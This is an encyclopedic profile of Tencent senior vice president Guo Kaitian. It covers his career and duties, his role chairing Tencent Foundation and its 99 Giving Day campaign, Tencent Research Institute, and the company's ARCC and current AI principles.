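# Guo Kaitian of Tencent: Career, Charitable Foundation and Tencent Research Institute

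## Who is Guo Kaitian, and what does Guo oversee at Tencent?

Guo Kaitian (郭凯天), known in English as Leon Guo, is a senior vice president of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Guo oversees the company's legal affairs, government relations, public relations, administration, building projects and purchasing. Guo also chairs the company's charity, Tencent Foundation, and its in-house Tencent Research Institute, which studies law, policy and the social effects of technology.

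Tencent started in Shenzhen in 1998 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in June 2004. It runs the messaging services Weixin (WeChat outside China) and QQ, publishes video games, and sells payment, advertising and cloud computing services. Tencent says in its 2024 social responsibility report, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024*, that more than a billion people use its communication and social services. It now also competes in AI against large rivals and start-ups. CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) identifies WeChat and the games business as the assets that could still give it an edge.

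### Career and title

The main source for Guo's career is a four-sentence biography on Tencent's website, *GUO Kaitian (Leon Guo)*. According to this biography, Guo took a Bachelor of Law degree at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law and then obtained "the legal qualification", presumably the one that China requires of practising lawyers. Guo joined Tencent in 2002, four years after it was founded and before it went public. Since September 2007 Guo has overseen public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing and public relations, administration, infrastructure projects, and procurement.

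That account is Tencent's own, and it omits the year of Guo's degree, any employer before 2002, Guo's job title between 2002 and 2007, and the date of the promotion to senior vice president. Tencent's older filings do not fill these gaps. *Directors, Senior Management and Employees*, a chapter of Tencent's June 2004 pre-listing prospectus, does not include Guo among the senior managers. Tencent's *Annual Report 2007* covers the year Guo's present duties began, but its biographical pages describe only the eight directors, and Guo was not one of them. No dated source was found for the promotion or for any work before 2002.

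The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's profile page, HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, has the heading "Senior Executive Vice President of Tencent", but the text below it and Tencent's own site both give Guo's title as senior vice president. These are two separate ranks at Tencent. The company's leadership page, Tencent's *Our people*, lists five senior executive vice presidents, including the heads of three business groups, and five senior vice presidents, including Guo and the chief financial officer, John Lo. The university's heading is most likely a mistake. The university page is also not independent support for the rest of the biography, since its wording is almost identical to Tencent's.

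### Who held these duties before?

It is harder to tell what "overseeing since September 2007" means. Tencent's *Proposed Issue of Senior Notes and Extract of Corporate and Financial Information*, published for bond investors in November 2011, lists eleven senior managers below the board and their duties. Guo is not on the list, and other people hold most of the duties that the website now dates to Guo's appointment in 2007. The table compares the 2004 prospectus and the 2011 bond document with the present biography.

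| Area | June 2004 | November 2011 | Present biography, "since September 2007" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal affairs | Chen Yidan | Chen Yidan | Guo |
| Administration | Chen Yidan | Chen Yidan | Guo |
| Government relations, public policy | Chen Yidan | Chen Yidan | Guo |
| Public relations | Xu Chenye | Xu Chenye | Guo |
| Marketing | Zeng Liqing (marketing teams) | Lau Seng Yee (brand strategy) | Guo |
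| Information security | nobody named | Li Haixiang | Guo |
| Infrastructure projects, procurement | nobody named | nobody named | Guo |

Chen, Xu and Zeng are three of Tencent's founders, and Chen was chief administration officer in both years.

The two accounts can both be true. Guo may have run the departments day to day from 2007 while Chen and the others answered for them at the top of the company, and may have taken over the senior role later. The case of another senior vice president, Xi Dan, supports this explanation. Tencent's web page *XI Dan* dates Xi's responsibility for talent development to May 2008, yet in 2011 Tencent credited human resources to Chen and left Xi, like Guo, off the list. Since both managers are missing, Tencent seems more likely to have listed only its top layer of managers than to have made an error about Guo. But the website may instead attach Guo's current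 duties to the date on which Guo received the first of them. Either way, the date is weak evidence that Guo was the most senior person in charge of all seven areas from 2007 onwards. Chen has since left executive work, and Tencent now lists Chen as an adviser emeritus.

### What the departments do

Public policy work at a company means dealing with the officials who write and apply the rules. In 2011 Tencent gave bond investors what it said was a partial list of ten national authorities that regulated its business, including the ministries responsible for public security, culture, commerce, and industry and information technology. Under the rules at the time, a company needed a licence from the industry ministry or its local branch to run a commercial website. It also had to pass an annual inspection, and it needed approval from other regulators if the site carried news, publications, education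 or medical information.

Tencent's parent is a Cayman Islands company, but Chinese rules limited foreign investors to half of any business like Tencent's. A 2009 notice also barred them from investing in online game operators or controlling them through contracts. Tencent relied on such contracts to control its Chinese operations. According to its 2007 annual report, Ma Huateng, the founder who leads the company, personally held 47.5% of a Chinese operating company, Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, and another founder, Zhang Zhidong, held 20%. The operating company agreed to pass all its surplus cash to the Cayman parent's subsidiaries in return for services and the use of their assets. Tencent warned investors in 2011 that it could face severe penalties or have to give up its interest in the operations if the government found that such agreements broke the rules. Tencent therefore needs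 good legal advice and good relations with regulators to stay in business, which makes public policy and legal affairs more important posts than their names suggest.

Legal affairs covers contracts, licences, intellectual property and lawsuits. The best-documented suits from these years are against Qihoo 360, a Chinese maker of security software. Early in 2011 Tencent sued Qihoo and a related company in Beijing for unfair competition, claiming that a Qihoo product called "Privacy Protector" made unfounded allegations about Tencent's software. In September the court ordered Qihoo to pay damages and repair the harm from its conduct, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in October. Tencent had brought a second case in Guangdong in August 2011 over another Qihoo product, "Kou Kou Bodyguard", which it said interfered with the lawful operation of its programs. Tencent's summary of the cases does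 not mention Guo, and the same document lists Chen as the person in charge of legal affairs, so the cases illustrate the legal department's work but are not evidence of anything Guo did.

In China, information security means both protecting systems and data from intruders and controlling what users post. Under regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2000, nobody may produce or spread online content in any of nine categories. Some, such as defamation and obscenity, would be familiar elsewhere. Others are political and very broad, covering content that harms the "dignity or interests of the state", spreads rumours or disturbs social order. Companies have to enforce this by monitoring their own sites, keeping forbidden content off them and removing whatever gets through. If they fail, the authorities can close a site or revoke its licence, and criminal penalties are possible.

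It is unclear from Tencent's biography of Guo whether "information security" has a technical or a regulatory meaning. In 2011 the company listed it among Li Haixiang's technical duties, next to network architecture and billing, which suggests the narrower, technical meaning at that time. In Guo's biography it appears between legal affairs and public relations, where the regulatory meaning is at least as natural. If Guo's department reviews user content, that is probably the part of the job that affects ordinary users most.

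Marketing and public relations covers Tencent's advertising for itself and its dealings with the press. The company spent RMB 297.4 million on selling and marketing in 2007, a small increase that it attributed mainly to promoting the brand of its web portal, QQ.com.

The remaining three areas are internal. Administration means running offices and services for staff, and procurement means buying goods and services from suppliers. "Infrastructure projects" are more likely to be buildings, such as offices, than data centres, because Tencent assigns the construction and operation of its data centres to a different division, the Technology and Engineering Group. That would also be a large job, since Tencent was growing fast. Its capital spending rose from RMB 478.1 million in 2006 to RMB 1,288.0 million in 2007, a total that includes land, property and construction in progress, but also intangible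 assets and RMB 313 million from the purchase of other companies.

Guo seems to have inherited a mixture of lobbying, law and office management that Tencent settled on early. Chen's portfolio in 2004 was much the same, with human resources in place of procurement and building. None of Guo's seven areas involves developing a product or running one of the company's business lines.

### Guo's place among Tencent's leaders

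Ma Huateng (Pony Ma) is Tencent's chairman and chief executive. Martin Lau, president since 2006, helps Ma manage the company day to day. Below them, Ren Yuxin is chief operating officer and heads two business groups, one for games and one for online platforms and content. Other executives run Weixin, the cloud business, and the Technology and Engineering Group. Guo's biography mentions neither a business group nor a board seat.

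AI development is in other hands as well. On 17 December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former researcher at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. As Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reported, Yao answers to Lau in that role. Yao also became head of the departments for AI infrastructure and for large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and in that second capacity answers to Lu Shan, who runs the Technology and Engineering Group. The post grew within months. In July 2026 Tencent merged the language model department with the one for multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and put Yao in charge of the result, according to the financial newspaper China Fund News, in 中国基金报's *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职* (2026). The reshuffle was still going on in August, when a source close to the company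 told Yicai Global, for *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026), that the role of the former multimodal head, Bo Liefeng, would probably change. (Hunyuan is Tencent's family of AI models.)

Tencent's biography of Guo does not mention AI, but the listed duties suggest that Guo's departments would normally deal with AI when a regulator sets conditions for a product, someone sues over one, or the company has to explain itself in public. Guo does not build Tencent's models or direct the people who do.

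Even in government relations, Guo does not always attend Tencent's meetings, or at least does not always appear in press reports of them. On 8 October 2026 Huang Kunming, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong and so the most powerful official in Tencent's home province, visited the company's headquarters. Ma spoke for Tencent, and Yao sat next to him. China News Service took the seating as a sign of how much the province and the company are staking on AI, according to a report relayed by the DoNews reporter Yang Liang in *马化腾与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈，腾讯首席 AI 科学家姚顺雨露面* (杨, 2026). Neither Yang's article nor the one in China Fund News mentions Guo.

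## What has Guo done as chairman of Tencent's charitable foundation?

Guo's visible work as chairman of Tencent Foundation has been to speak for it, mainly about 99 Giving Day, the online campaign that raises money for Chinese charities every September. Guo explained the campaign's aims in 2019 and 2022. Other managers explained its rules, and no available source credits Guo with a particular rule or grant.

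### Who set up the foundation?

The foundation began in 2007, less than a year before the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008. According to Tencent's *The Transformative Power of 99 Giving Day* (2022), the disaster was the first major boost to online giving in China. Payment services, including Tencent's Tenpay, opened donation channels and took in about RMB 65 million.

Tencent has credited several people with founding it. In its biography of Guo, Tencent makes Guo "responsible for the establishment" of the foundation. But its press release on the 2018 campaign, Tencent's *Ushering in a new era of “rational charity”* (2018), calls Chen Yidan "founder and honorary Chairman". Chen Yidan is the Tencent co-founder who held the administrative and legal portfolio before Guo. A profile from Chen Yidan's own education prize, the Yidan Prize's *Dr Charles CHEN Yidan*, also has Chen Yidan leading the launch.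 In its *Corporate Social Responsibility Report 2013/14*, Tencent names Ma Huateng, Chen Yidan and Martin Lau as initiators. Where that report quotes Guo, on patents and on a data centre in Tianjin, it gives Guo's title only as senior vice president. (This at least shows that Guo's undated promotion to that rank came no later than about 2015.)

Chen Yidan and Guo may both deserve credit. Tencent says Guo took charge of administration and legal affairs in the year the foundation was set up, so Chen may have sponsored the project while Guo organised it. But the evidence for Guo's role is much weaker, consisting of one undated sentence, while a series of dated documents credits Chen.

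The date Guo became chairman is unknown. The earliest dated source that names him in the post is Tencent's *RMB1.783 Billion Donated by 48 Million Individuals* (2019), a press release that translates the title as "president". In 2018, Chen Yidan and the secretary-general, Zhai Hongxin, spoke for the foundation, and that year's release does not mention Guo. The foundation's leadership may have changed between the two campaigns, but this is only weak evidence that it did.

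### How does Guo's post differ from Chen Juhong's?

Tencent has a second, larger vehicle for its social spending, which Guo does not run. On 19 April 2021 the company announced a Sustainable Social Value unit, with an initial RMB 50 billion promised for science, education, rural development, carbon reduction and other causes. Tencent's *腾讯发布新蓝图，“可持续社会价值创新”成为核心战略* (2021) names Chen Juhong, a vice president who had overseen Tencent News, as its head. Chen, a former journalist, joined the company in 2006, according to the World Economic Forum's *Caitlyn Chen Juhong*. According to Tencent's *可持续作答* (2026), the unit's projects had cost RMB 15.7 billion by its fifth anniversary, or a little under a third of the initial promise.

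The foundation and the new unit both run parts of 99 Giving Day. The new unit took over Tencent's donation platform, the website and app the public uses to give, while the foundation supplies the matching funds. In 2022 Liu Qin was both head of the platform and deputy secretary-general of the foundation. Guo and Chen Juhong both spoke for that year's campaign, so a decision about it could have come from either body.

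### How does 99 Giving Day work?

The campaign takes its name from 9 September. Tencent now calls it 久久公益节, in which 久久 sounds like "99" and means "for a very long time". It lasted three days at first, ten in 2021 and 2022, and nine in 2025 and 2026.

A charity applying to list a project on the platform must be formally registered. A small group without a licence to raise money from the public must work through a larger charity that has one. Tencent then checks the applicant's legal standing, financial disclosure and arrangements with partners, and whether the project is sound. In 2018 it turned away more than 1,000 organisations because their accounts or annual reports were inadequate. For 2019 it added independent audits and random checks.

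Users choose a project on their phones, often after a friend sends them a link. Since 2018, Tencent has shown them a page it calls the "cooler" before they pay, which gives details of the project and prompts them to think again. Tencent kept the page even though the share of users who went on to donate fell over the next six months. People can also take part without paying, for example by donating the steps their phone counts, which the foundation or a sponsor converts into money. Charities have to publish what they spend afterwards. They also held 103 open online meetings between April and the end of August 2022, at which donors could question project managers.

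Matching funds come on top. In the first year, 2015, Tencent added one yuan for every yuan that the public gave, according to Han, Lee and Song, in *From Crowdfunding to Crowd Mobilization* (2023). Since then it has shared the money out by formulas that change from year to year. The total is more or less fixed, so the average match depends on how much everyone else gives:

- In 2018 the public gave RMB 830 million and the foundation added RMB 299.99 million, about 0.36 yuan per yuan.
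- In 2019 the public gave RMB 1,783 million and the foundation added RMB 399.99 million, about 0.22 yuan per yuan.

The foundation therefore added an average of RMB 36 to every RMB 100 donated in 2018 but only RMB 22 in 2019, although it had raised its total contribution by a third. The average fell to about RMB 15 in 2020, based on figures from Han and colleagues.

Because the matching fund is fixed, a charity that brings in more donors takes a larger share of it at the expense of other charities. This rewards both hard campaigning and cheating. A charity can donate its own money to its own project, or have employees donate and quietly repay them, and then keep the match. At the 2018 average matching rate, RMB 100 donated this way would have returned RMB 136 to the charity. A Tencent audit published in October 2017 put such fake donations at 1.26% of matching funds. The true share may well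 be higher, since private repayments are not visible on the platform.

### Why did the rules change in 2024?

For the 2024 campaign, the foundation offered RMB 200 million in matching funds and, for the first time, divided them into three pools. Jin Jinping, a legal scholar who directs a centre for nonprofit law at Peking University, explained the split and the case for it in *99 十年* (2024).

| Pot | Amount | Who could draw on it |
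|---|---|---|
| "Surprise" matching | RMB 50 million | any member of the public |
| "Exclusive" matching | RMB 100 million | users with a long record of giving |
| "Diverse participation" | RMB 50 million | people taking part through other settings, such as other internet products |

Another RMB 200 million went to charities as incentives, under 13 criteria meant to reward good practice.

Jin's main argument is that people who have given for years have learned to judge projects and should be trusted with more say over where the match goes, rather than having the money spread over everyone alike, as under earlier rules. The change probably also makes cheating less profitable, because an account opened for the occasion has no history and so has no access to half the money. Jin is broadly sympathetic to the campaign but had doubts about the incentives and warned that numerical criteria can distort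 the values they are supposed to measure.

By this time matching had become a small part of the campaign. RMB 200 million was then worth about US$28 million, while the 2024 campaign raised US$532 million, according to Tencent's *99 Giving Day* (2025). When Jin asked people around the country whether they would still take part if matching stopped, most hesitated and then said they would, though perhaps with less energy.

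### How much has the campaign grown?

Almost all the figures come from Tencent, and the unit changes along the way.

| Year | Number taking part | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.05 million donors | RMB 130 million |
| 2018 | 28 million donations | RMB 830 million from the public |
| 2019 | 48 million donors | RMB 1,783 million from the public |
| 2021 | 68.7 million donors or donations | RMB 3,570 million |
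| 2024 | 289 million participants, 46 million donations | US$532 million |
| 2025 | 148 million participants | no total found |
| 2026 | 137 million participants | no total found |

The campaign grew very fast up to 2021, but the number of donors is uncertain. Tencent reported in English that 68.7 million "people" donated in 2021. *2022年99公益日正式启动 “一花一梦想”点燃全民公益共创潮* (2022), from the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), gives the same number as 人次, which counts a person once for each donation. If the reported figures are taken at face value, the average gift fell from about RMB 63 in 2015 to RMB 52 in 2021, so the growth came from more giving rather than bigger gifts.

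The later figures for "participants" include people who only clicked, shared or played. Tencent's headline number is now "acts of kindness" or "good deeds", with more than 700 million in 2024, 530 million in 2025 and 640 million in 2026. The Chongqing news site Hualong (华龙网) reported the 2026 figures in *2026久久公益节收官 6.4亿件好事发生* (2026). Some of these deeds take very little effort. For example, users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant, can let it tend a virtual garden for them until it has earned a meal for a child in a poor area. The figures of 68.7 million for 2021 and 137 million for 2026 therefore don't show that giving doubled. Participant numbers are comparable only from 2024 to 2026, and they halved in 2025 and fell slightly again in 2026.

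The platform as a whole, which operates all year, had raised RMB 37.4 billion by the end of March 2026.

### Is the campaign good for small charities?

Small charities need the money but resent some of what they have to do to get it. In September 2021 the news site Sixth Tone spoke to two groups in Shenzhen that work with migrants. Dili, which helps migrant workers, had been close to collapse and raised RMB 60,000 in that year's campaign. Its head said in the resulting article, *Can the Internet Save China’s Grassroots NGOs?* (2021), that Dili had received only a small share of the matching funds in earlier years, and that most donations went to famous or state-backed organisations. "It's a love-hate relationship," the head said. The other group, Green Rose, stayed out that year to leave the money to charities in greater need. These are two people's impressions, and the article doesn't break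 down where the matching funds went.

Han and colleagues studied a single case in much more depth, a child-welfare charity they call SW in one of the poorest counties of Shandong province. One researcher made three field trips between 2020 and 2022. The team also observed the charity online for a year, joined its internal WeChat groups, interviewed ten core staff for about an hour and a half each, and kept in touch with 30 volunteers.

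SW began in 2011 as a photography club whose members sometimes raised money for the children they met. It registered as a charity in January 2016 to join 99 Giving Day. The campaign soon became its main source of income and brought in nearly RMB 6 million in 2019, about twice what the county government budgeted for child welfare the following year. To meet Tencent's requirements, SW built a filing system for its cases, wrote a code of conduct and began publishing its accounts. Han and colleagues conclude that without the campaign, many groups like SW would have had little chance to become formal organisations.

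Preparing for three days of giving took up a large part of the charity's working year. Work began at least three months ahead, and staff and volunteers visited every village and business in the county. They also had to relearn the rules each year, sometimes only days before the start, and explain them to local firms that would not give if they could not follow them. "We are very tired of these changing rules," a senior project manager said.

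The success of SW's campaign also drew in the local government. From 2019 county leaders asked government offices and schools to support it, which brought in pupils and their parents. According to the charity's associate director, officials did not set a quota or order anyone to give, but a parent who hears of a collection through a child's school may not feel entirely free to refuse. Han and colleagues argue that the county came to treat the proceeds as a supplement to its own welfare budget. The money in this case came largely from door-to-door organising with official backing rather than from spontaneous online generosity.

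SW is only one of thousands of charities. It was unusually successful, and its work fitted the government's campaign against poverty. The study therefore cannot show what happens to groups that fail, or to those whose causes officials dislike. But the complaint about changing rules probably applies widely, because every charity on the platform faces the same rules.

Tencent cannot easily answer that complaint, because it made many of the changes in response to earlier criticism. More checks make fraud harder and give donors better information, but they also mean more paperwork for a charity with two full-time staff. Tencent has tried to offset this with direct help. In 2022 the foundation set aside RMB 100 million, on top of its RMB 300 million for matching, partly to reward charities for their work throughout the year. In 2025 Tencent put about US$28 million into the sector, including training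 and grants that charities could spend as they chose. It also offered 15 digital tools for tasks such as tracking projects and reporting to donors. Such grants seem a better remedy than another matching formula, because charities don't have to recruit large numbers of people to get them.

Guo's statements are consistent with this, though general. In 2019 Guo said that the campaign should not focus only on three days of fundraising and should help the charity sector make lasting progress. At the 2022 launch Guo described it as a testing ground for solving social problems. According to 环球网, Guo added that it aimed to let ordinary people of goodwill, whatever their age, job or income, do good together.

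The main feature of the 2026 campaign was a folded-paper "wish" on the user's screen, such as a school bag or a tree. The user opened it and recruited friends to do the same. Once enough people had joined, a company paid for the wish and a charity carried out the work. More than 21 million people took part. Two commentators who admire the format described the problems it was meant to fix. 数字力场 (2026), in *激活“弱连接的力量”，互联网公益才能“久久”*, argued that many people had been giving only because a friend asked and refusing was awkward. 予欣 (2026), in *腾讯公益的边界，正在打开*, wrote that disputes that year over how charities used donations had made the public less willing to trust them.

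The campaign is about as open to the public as Guo said it should be, since joining in is free. It may have become less open to charities. Tencent counted 7,700 organisations in 2021, 2,500 in 2022 and 1,800 in 2025, and Hualong reported just over 1,900 in 2026. Part of the fall may come from a change in how Tencent counts organisations that raise money through a larger partner, and the published totals do not show how many of the organisations no longer counted were small.

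## What is Guo's part in Tencent Research Institute, and what has Guo said about technology and AI?

Tencent says Guo led the formation of Tencent Research Institute, which Guo now chairs. Jason Si (司晓), the dean, directs its research. The institute's best-known work on AI ethics comes from Si and from Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng. Guo's fullest known statements on technology are from 2022 and cover charity and popular science. A limited search found nothing by Guo on AI risk, safety or regulation from 2023 to 2026.

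### Who runs the institute?

Tencent's biography of Guo does not include the institute's founding date or a description of the chairman's duties. The institute dates one of its projects to 2017, so it was probably operating by then.

Si's job is much better documented. According to *Jason Si*, a biography on the website of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's law faculty, Si has a doctorate in law and is a vice president of Tencent, a rank below Guo's. Si is in charge of the company's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, online platforms and new technology. Si also edits a journal, *Internet Frontiers*, has organised the compilation of a Digital China Index, and has written dozens of research reports. Several universities have given Si teaching or research posts, including Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where Guo studied.

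Guo and Si both took part in the opening of a research centre on technology and business at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 30 May 2025. Si gave a keynote address as director of the institute, and Guo helped unveil the plaque as a member of the centre's advisory committee (HKUST, 2025). The university's caption gives Guo's rank at Tencent but doesn't mention Guo's position as chair of the institute. The centre studies how AI and robotics change companies and industries, with money from Hu Yu, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK. The committee seat is the closest thing to an AI research post in Guo's record, though such seats often involve little work.

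Guo is a natural choice to chair the institute because its subjects overlap with the policy and legal work Guo oversees. But no available source shows whether Guo chooses its topics, approves its reports or controls its budget, so the chair could be a working post or mostly an honorary one.

The institute is also not a neutral observer of the industry. In 2024 Si, a Tencent executive, published *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, a paper on large AI models, in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper uses Tencent's own Hunyuan models as its main example and credits the company with breakthroughs. Such a paper can still be accurate and useful.

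### Where did Tech for Good come from?

Tech for Good (科技向善) began as a Tencent Research Institute project in 2017, and CUHK Law credits Si with initiating it. *Tony Zhang*, a short web page by the institute about the project, lists two aims. New technology should benefit most people, and companies should take responsibility, through their products and services, for seeing that people use it well. The institute planned to pursue these aims through interviews, surveys, case studies, an award, an annual forum, and research on how users behave and how technology affects society.

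The page takes its title from a remark by Zhang Zhidong (Tony Zhang), one of Tencent's founders, that Tech for Good "is product ability". He seems to mean that doing good is part of making a good product, so product teams cannot leave it to a charity department.

Tencent has since adopted the slogan as its corporate mission. Guo may have backed the project as chairman, but the institute and CUHK Law name only Zhang and Si.

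### What does ARCC require?

ARCC, Tencent's early set of AI principles, started with Ma. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, Ma said that AI would bring unprecedented challenges and that traditional security methods had to change, according to *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018). On an undated web page, Tencent Research Institute credits Ma with proposing that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si translated the four words, worked out what each should mean, and named the set ARCC, pronounced "ark". Si compared it to Noah's Ark, calling it an "ethical ark" for the healthy development of AI.

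*Available* means that as many people as possible should benefit from AI, so that it does not open a gap between people with and without the technology. AI should respect human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, and should add to human wisdom and creativity. The principle also covers fairness, so developers should use accurate and representative data, and look for and remove bias. The institute suggested audits, impact assessments and ethics boards as possible checks.

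*Reliable* AI is safe, withstands cyberattacks and protects privacy. Developers should test it rigorously first. The institute also listed "political security" here, which in Chinese official usage means the security of the political system and Communist Party rule. Western companies' AI principles do not normally include political security.

*Comprehensible* means less here than the word suggests. Users should receive an explanation of a decision "where appropriate", but not necessarily of how the system works internally. Different people should get different amounts of information, and a company may consider its intellectual property when deciding how much to tell them. However, users should be able to challenge decisions that AI makes or assists, and people harmed by AI should get relief.

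*Controllable* means that humans keep effective control, that developers define where AI may be used, and that its benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The institute also added a precautionary clause to ARCC about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass them. Neither existed yet, but the institute wanted them to serve the interests of humanity if either appeared.

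The institute did not say who would measure the benefits and risks or what would happen to a company that fell short. It did accept that ethics was "just the beginning", and it outlined further rules ranging from social convention and self-regulation, through binding standards and regulations, to criminal and international law.

By April 2020 the wording had changed slightly. Tencent Research Institute's slides, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), replace "political" security with "social" security and add that humans take responsibility for AI. They also narrow the duty to explain, so that companies need not give the complete algorithm or every step a system took. The slides keep the AGI clause, although they describe the AI of the time as unable to solve "difficult, complex" problems.

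### How do Tencent's current principles differ?

Tencent now publishes a shorter list, its *Responsible AI Principles*, without a date or a named author. In it, Tencent makes five commitments:

- AI should always serve humanity.
- The company will keep improving how it manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
- It will look for hazards during research, deployment and operation, and will set "safety red lines".
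- It will tell users what AI can and cannot do.
- It will work with others on technical standards and responsible use.

The table compares this list with ARCC.

| Subject | ARCC | Current principles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Benefit as many people as possible; respect rights and dignity | Serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good |
| Fairness | Sound data, with audits and ethics boards as possible checks | One of several risks that Tencent manages |
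| Transparency | Explain decisions where appropriate | Explain or label AI, and state its limits |
| People harmed by AI | May challenge decisions and should get relief | No equivalent |
| Control | Effective human control; benefits substantially outweigh risks | Red lines, and procedures for hazards and emergencies |
| AGI and ASI | Must serve the interests of humanity | No specific mention |
| Outside rules | A range from social convention to international law | Technical standards and work with industry |

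The current principles are mostly about what Tencent does, whereas ARCC is mostly about what any AI should be like. This is an improvement in one respect, because a company can more easily act on an emergency procedure than on a wish that AI be controllable. Tencent now also commits to watching for problems both before and after release.

Under ARCC, users could expect to contest a decision and get help if AI caused harm, but the current list drops both promises. Tencent does not say where its red lines are, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has crossed one.

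The missing AGI clause is harder to interpret. Tencent may think its commitment that AI should "always serve humanity" covers all present and future systems, and it may have unpublished internal rules. Still, the institute wrote about superintelligence when AI was far less capable than it is now, and Tencent's public principles no longer mention it. No available source explains why, or connects Guo with either text.

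### What is the institute working on now?

The institute's recent public work on AI has dealt largely with jobs and organisations. On 26 May 2026 it held a forum, "Living with AI", with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong. More than 300 people came, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026). Si and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania gave keynotes, Si's on how AI changes individual experience and organisations. The organisers also released a report, *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*, on how AI is changing organisations. Speakers discussed what happens to the economy, society and truth once intellectual ability is no longer scarce, and a closing session covered the practical and ethical limits of AI in medicine.

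One of the case studies was Tencent's own assistant, WorkBuddy. According to the faculty's summary, participants called for society to be open, cautious and collaborative, and to keep improving its governance of AI. Few people would object to that, and it doesn't specify what the rules should be. The faculty's account does not mention Guo.

### What did Guo say in May 2022?

Guo's most detailed available speech on technology opened the 2022 China Internet Philanthropy Summit, held online on 20 May. Guo chaired the summit's organising committee. Huanqiu (环球网) published the full text in *数字有新益，到底新在哪、益在哪？* (2022).

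Guo began with the Communist Party's definition of China's main problem, the tension between people's growing need for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate" development. Guo took "inadequate" to mean that the country needed growth and "unbalanced" to mean that it needed fairness, and argued that charity should work on both. Guo said that 90% of the money raised on Tencent's donation platform in 2020 went to poverty relief and rural projects. Charities used to bring villagers food, clothes and medicine, later brought teaching and job training, and by 2022 were training local leaders. Guo described digital technology as the bridges and boats for this work.

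The main part of the speech describes three levels at which technology can help.

At the first level, people use technology to help themselves. Guo's example was hearing loss, which affects more than 27.8 million people in China. Many of them use hearing aids or cochlear implants, which need regular and costly adjustment by someone else. Guo said that an app of only 30 megabytes now used AI to let them adjust the devices themselves. Similarly, a project at Tsinghua University turned pictures into raised images that blind people can touch. Guo did not say how many people used the hearing app or how well it worked compared with a specialist, so the example is weak evidence that AI did what Guo hoped it would.

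The second level is technology for people who help others. During a Covid outbreak in Shenzhen, Tencent and the city's Communist Youth League built a mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger one, for the city's more than 2.7 million volunteers. The old sign-up form worked only on a computer, had more than ten fields and used small type, so many willing people gave up, especially older ones. The developers simplified the form, enlarged the type and made it easier to share photographs. This is Guo's most convincing example because it includes a specific obstacle and a way to remove it, but Guo gave no before-and-after figures and said that data could not capture this kind of work.

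The third level is public platforms, which Guo argued lower the cost of doing good by connecting many people's goodwill. Guo gave two examples: a project by the charitable arm of the property company Vanke to map how Chinese cities deal with their rubbish, and a Tencent programme to help charities copy methods that had worked elsewhere. Guo gave no cost for either example and no figures from 99 Giving Day, so this is the least supported part of the argument.

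Guo also warned that digital tools have a "threshold" that keeps some people out. Putting a service online is not enough, and designers have to consider old people and people with disabilities from the start. Services should become usable, then easy to use, and then something people like to use. Guo mentioned a charity that planned large-scale online classes to teach old people digital skills, although people who struggle to get online may also struggle to reach an online class.

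Guo also urged charities to learn how to build and run a shared online document before the next emergency. People had used one to ask for and offer help during the 2021 floods in Henan province, and such documents had since become almost standard in disasters.

### What is the Human Tech Tree?

Later in 2022 Guo described a plan to chart the history of science as a "Human Tech Tree". Tencent published Guo's account when it presented the tree at its WE Summit, an annual event where leading scientists speak to the public. The basic sciences are the tree's roots, and later discoveries are its branches, which often cross and produce new ones.

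Tencent was working on the project with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of the natural sciences and its national science library. They planned to go through what Guo called "billions" of papers and patents, pick out the key information, and use AI and immersive displays to turn the results into a picture. Guo said the task was too large for any one company. AI would sort and present the information, but Guo did not discuss how the partners would check its selections. This is difficult because a history of science depends on deciding which discoveries mattered and who deserves the credit.

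Tencent also planned a museum for the project in Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen. Guo said it would have four permanent exhibitions, space for temporary ones, a cinema, a multipurpose arena, educational games and an online tour using Tencent's AI and games technology. Guo gave no opening date, and it is unconfirmed whether the museum has opened.

The article is less direct evidence of Guo's thinking than the May speech. Tencent presented the article as Guo's thoughts, but most of it uses "we" and reads like company publicity, so Guo's own words are hard to separate from an editor's.

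### Has Guo taken a position on AI risk or regulation?

The search found no such statement from 2023 to 2026, when chatbots spread and AI became a major concern for governments. But the search was not exhaustive, and Guo may have addressed the subject in a preface to one of the institute's books, at a Chinese forum or in a private meeting with officials.

Another executive, Xi Dan, the senior vice president responsible for staff, spoke for Tencent about AI on at least two large occasions. At Tencent's summit on AI and sustainable development in Beijing on 3 December 2025, Xi argued that AI can produce practical solutions when human-centred values guide it, according to Tencent's *S Summit 2025* (2025). 北京商报's *腾讯集团高级副总裁奚丹：头部企业要从AI受益者转为共建者* (2026) covers Xi's speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. Xi said there that leading technology companies should take the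 main responsibility for building AI infrastructure and solving key technical problems, and that Tencent would put computing power and data centres first. Xi also called people the measure of AI's development, which is close to Guo's theme of 2022. The published summaries of both speeches give no detail on safety rules.

In the 2022 speech and the Human Tech Tree article, Guo treated AI as a useful tool for charity and education. Guo did not address which AI systems are dangerous, what their developers must do about it, or who should check that they do it, so Guo's own statements do not amount to a view on AI governance.

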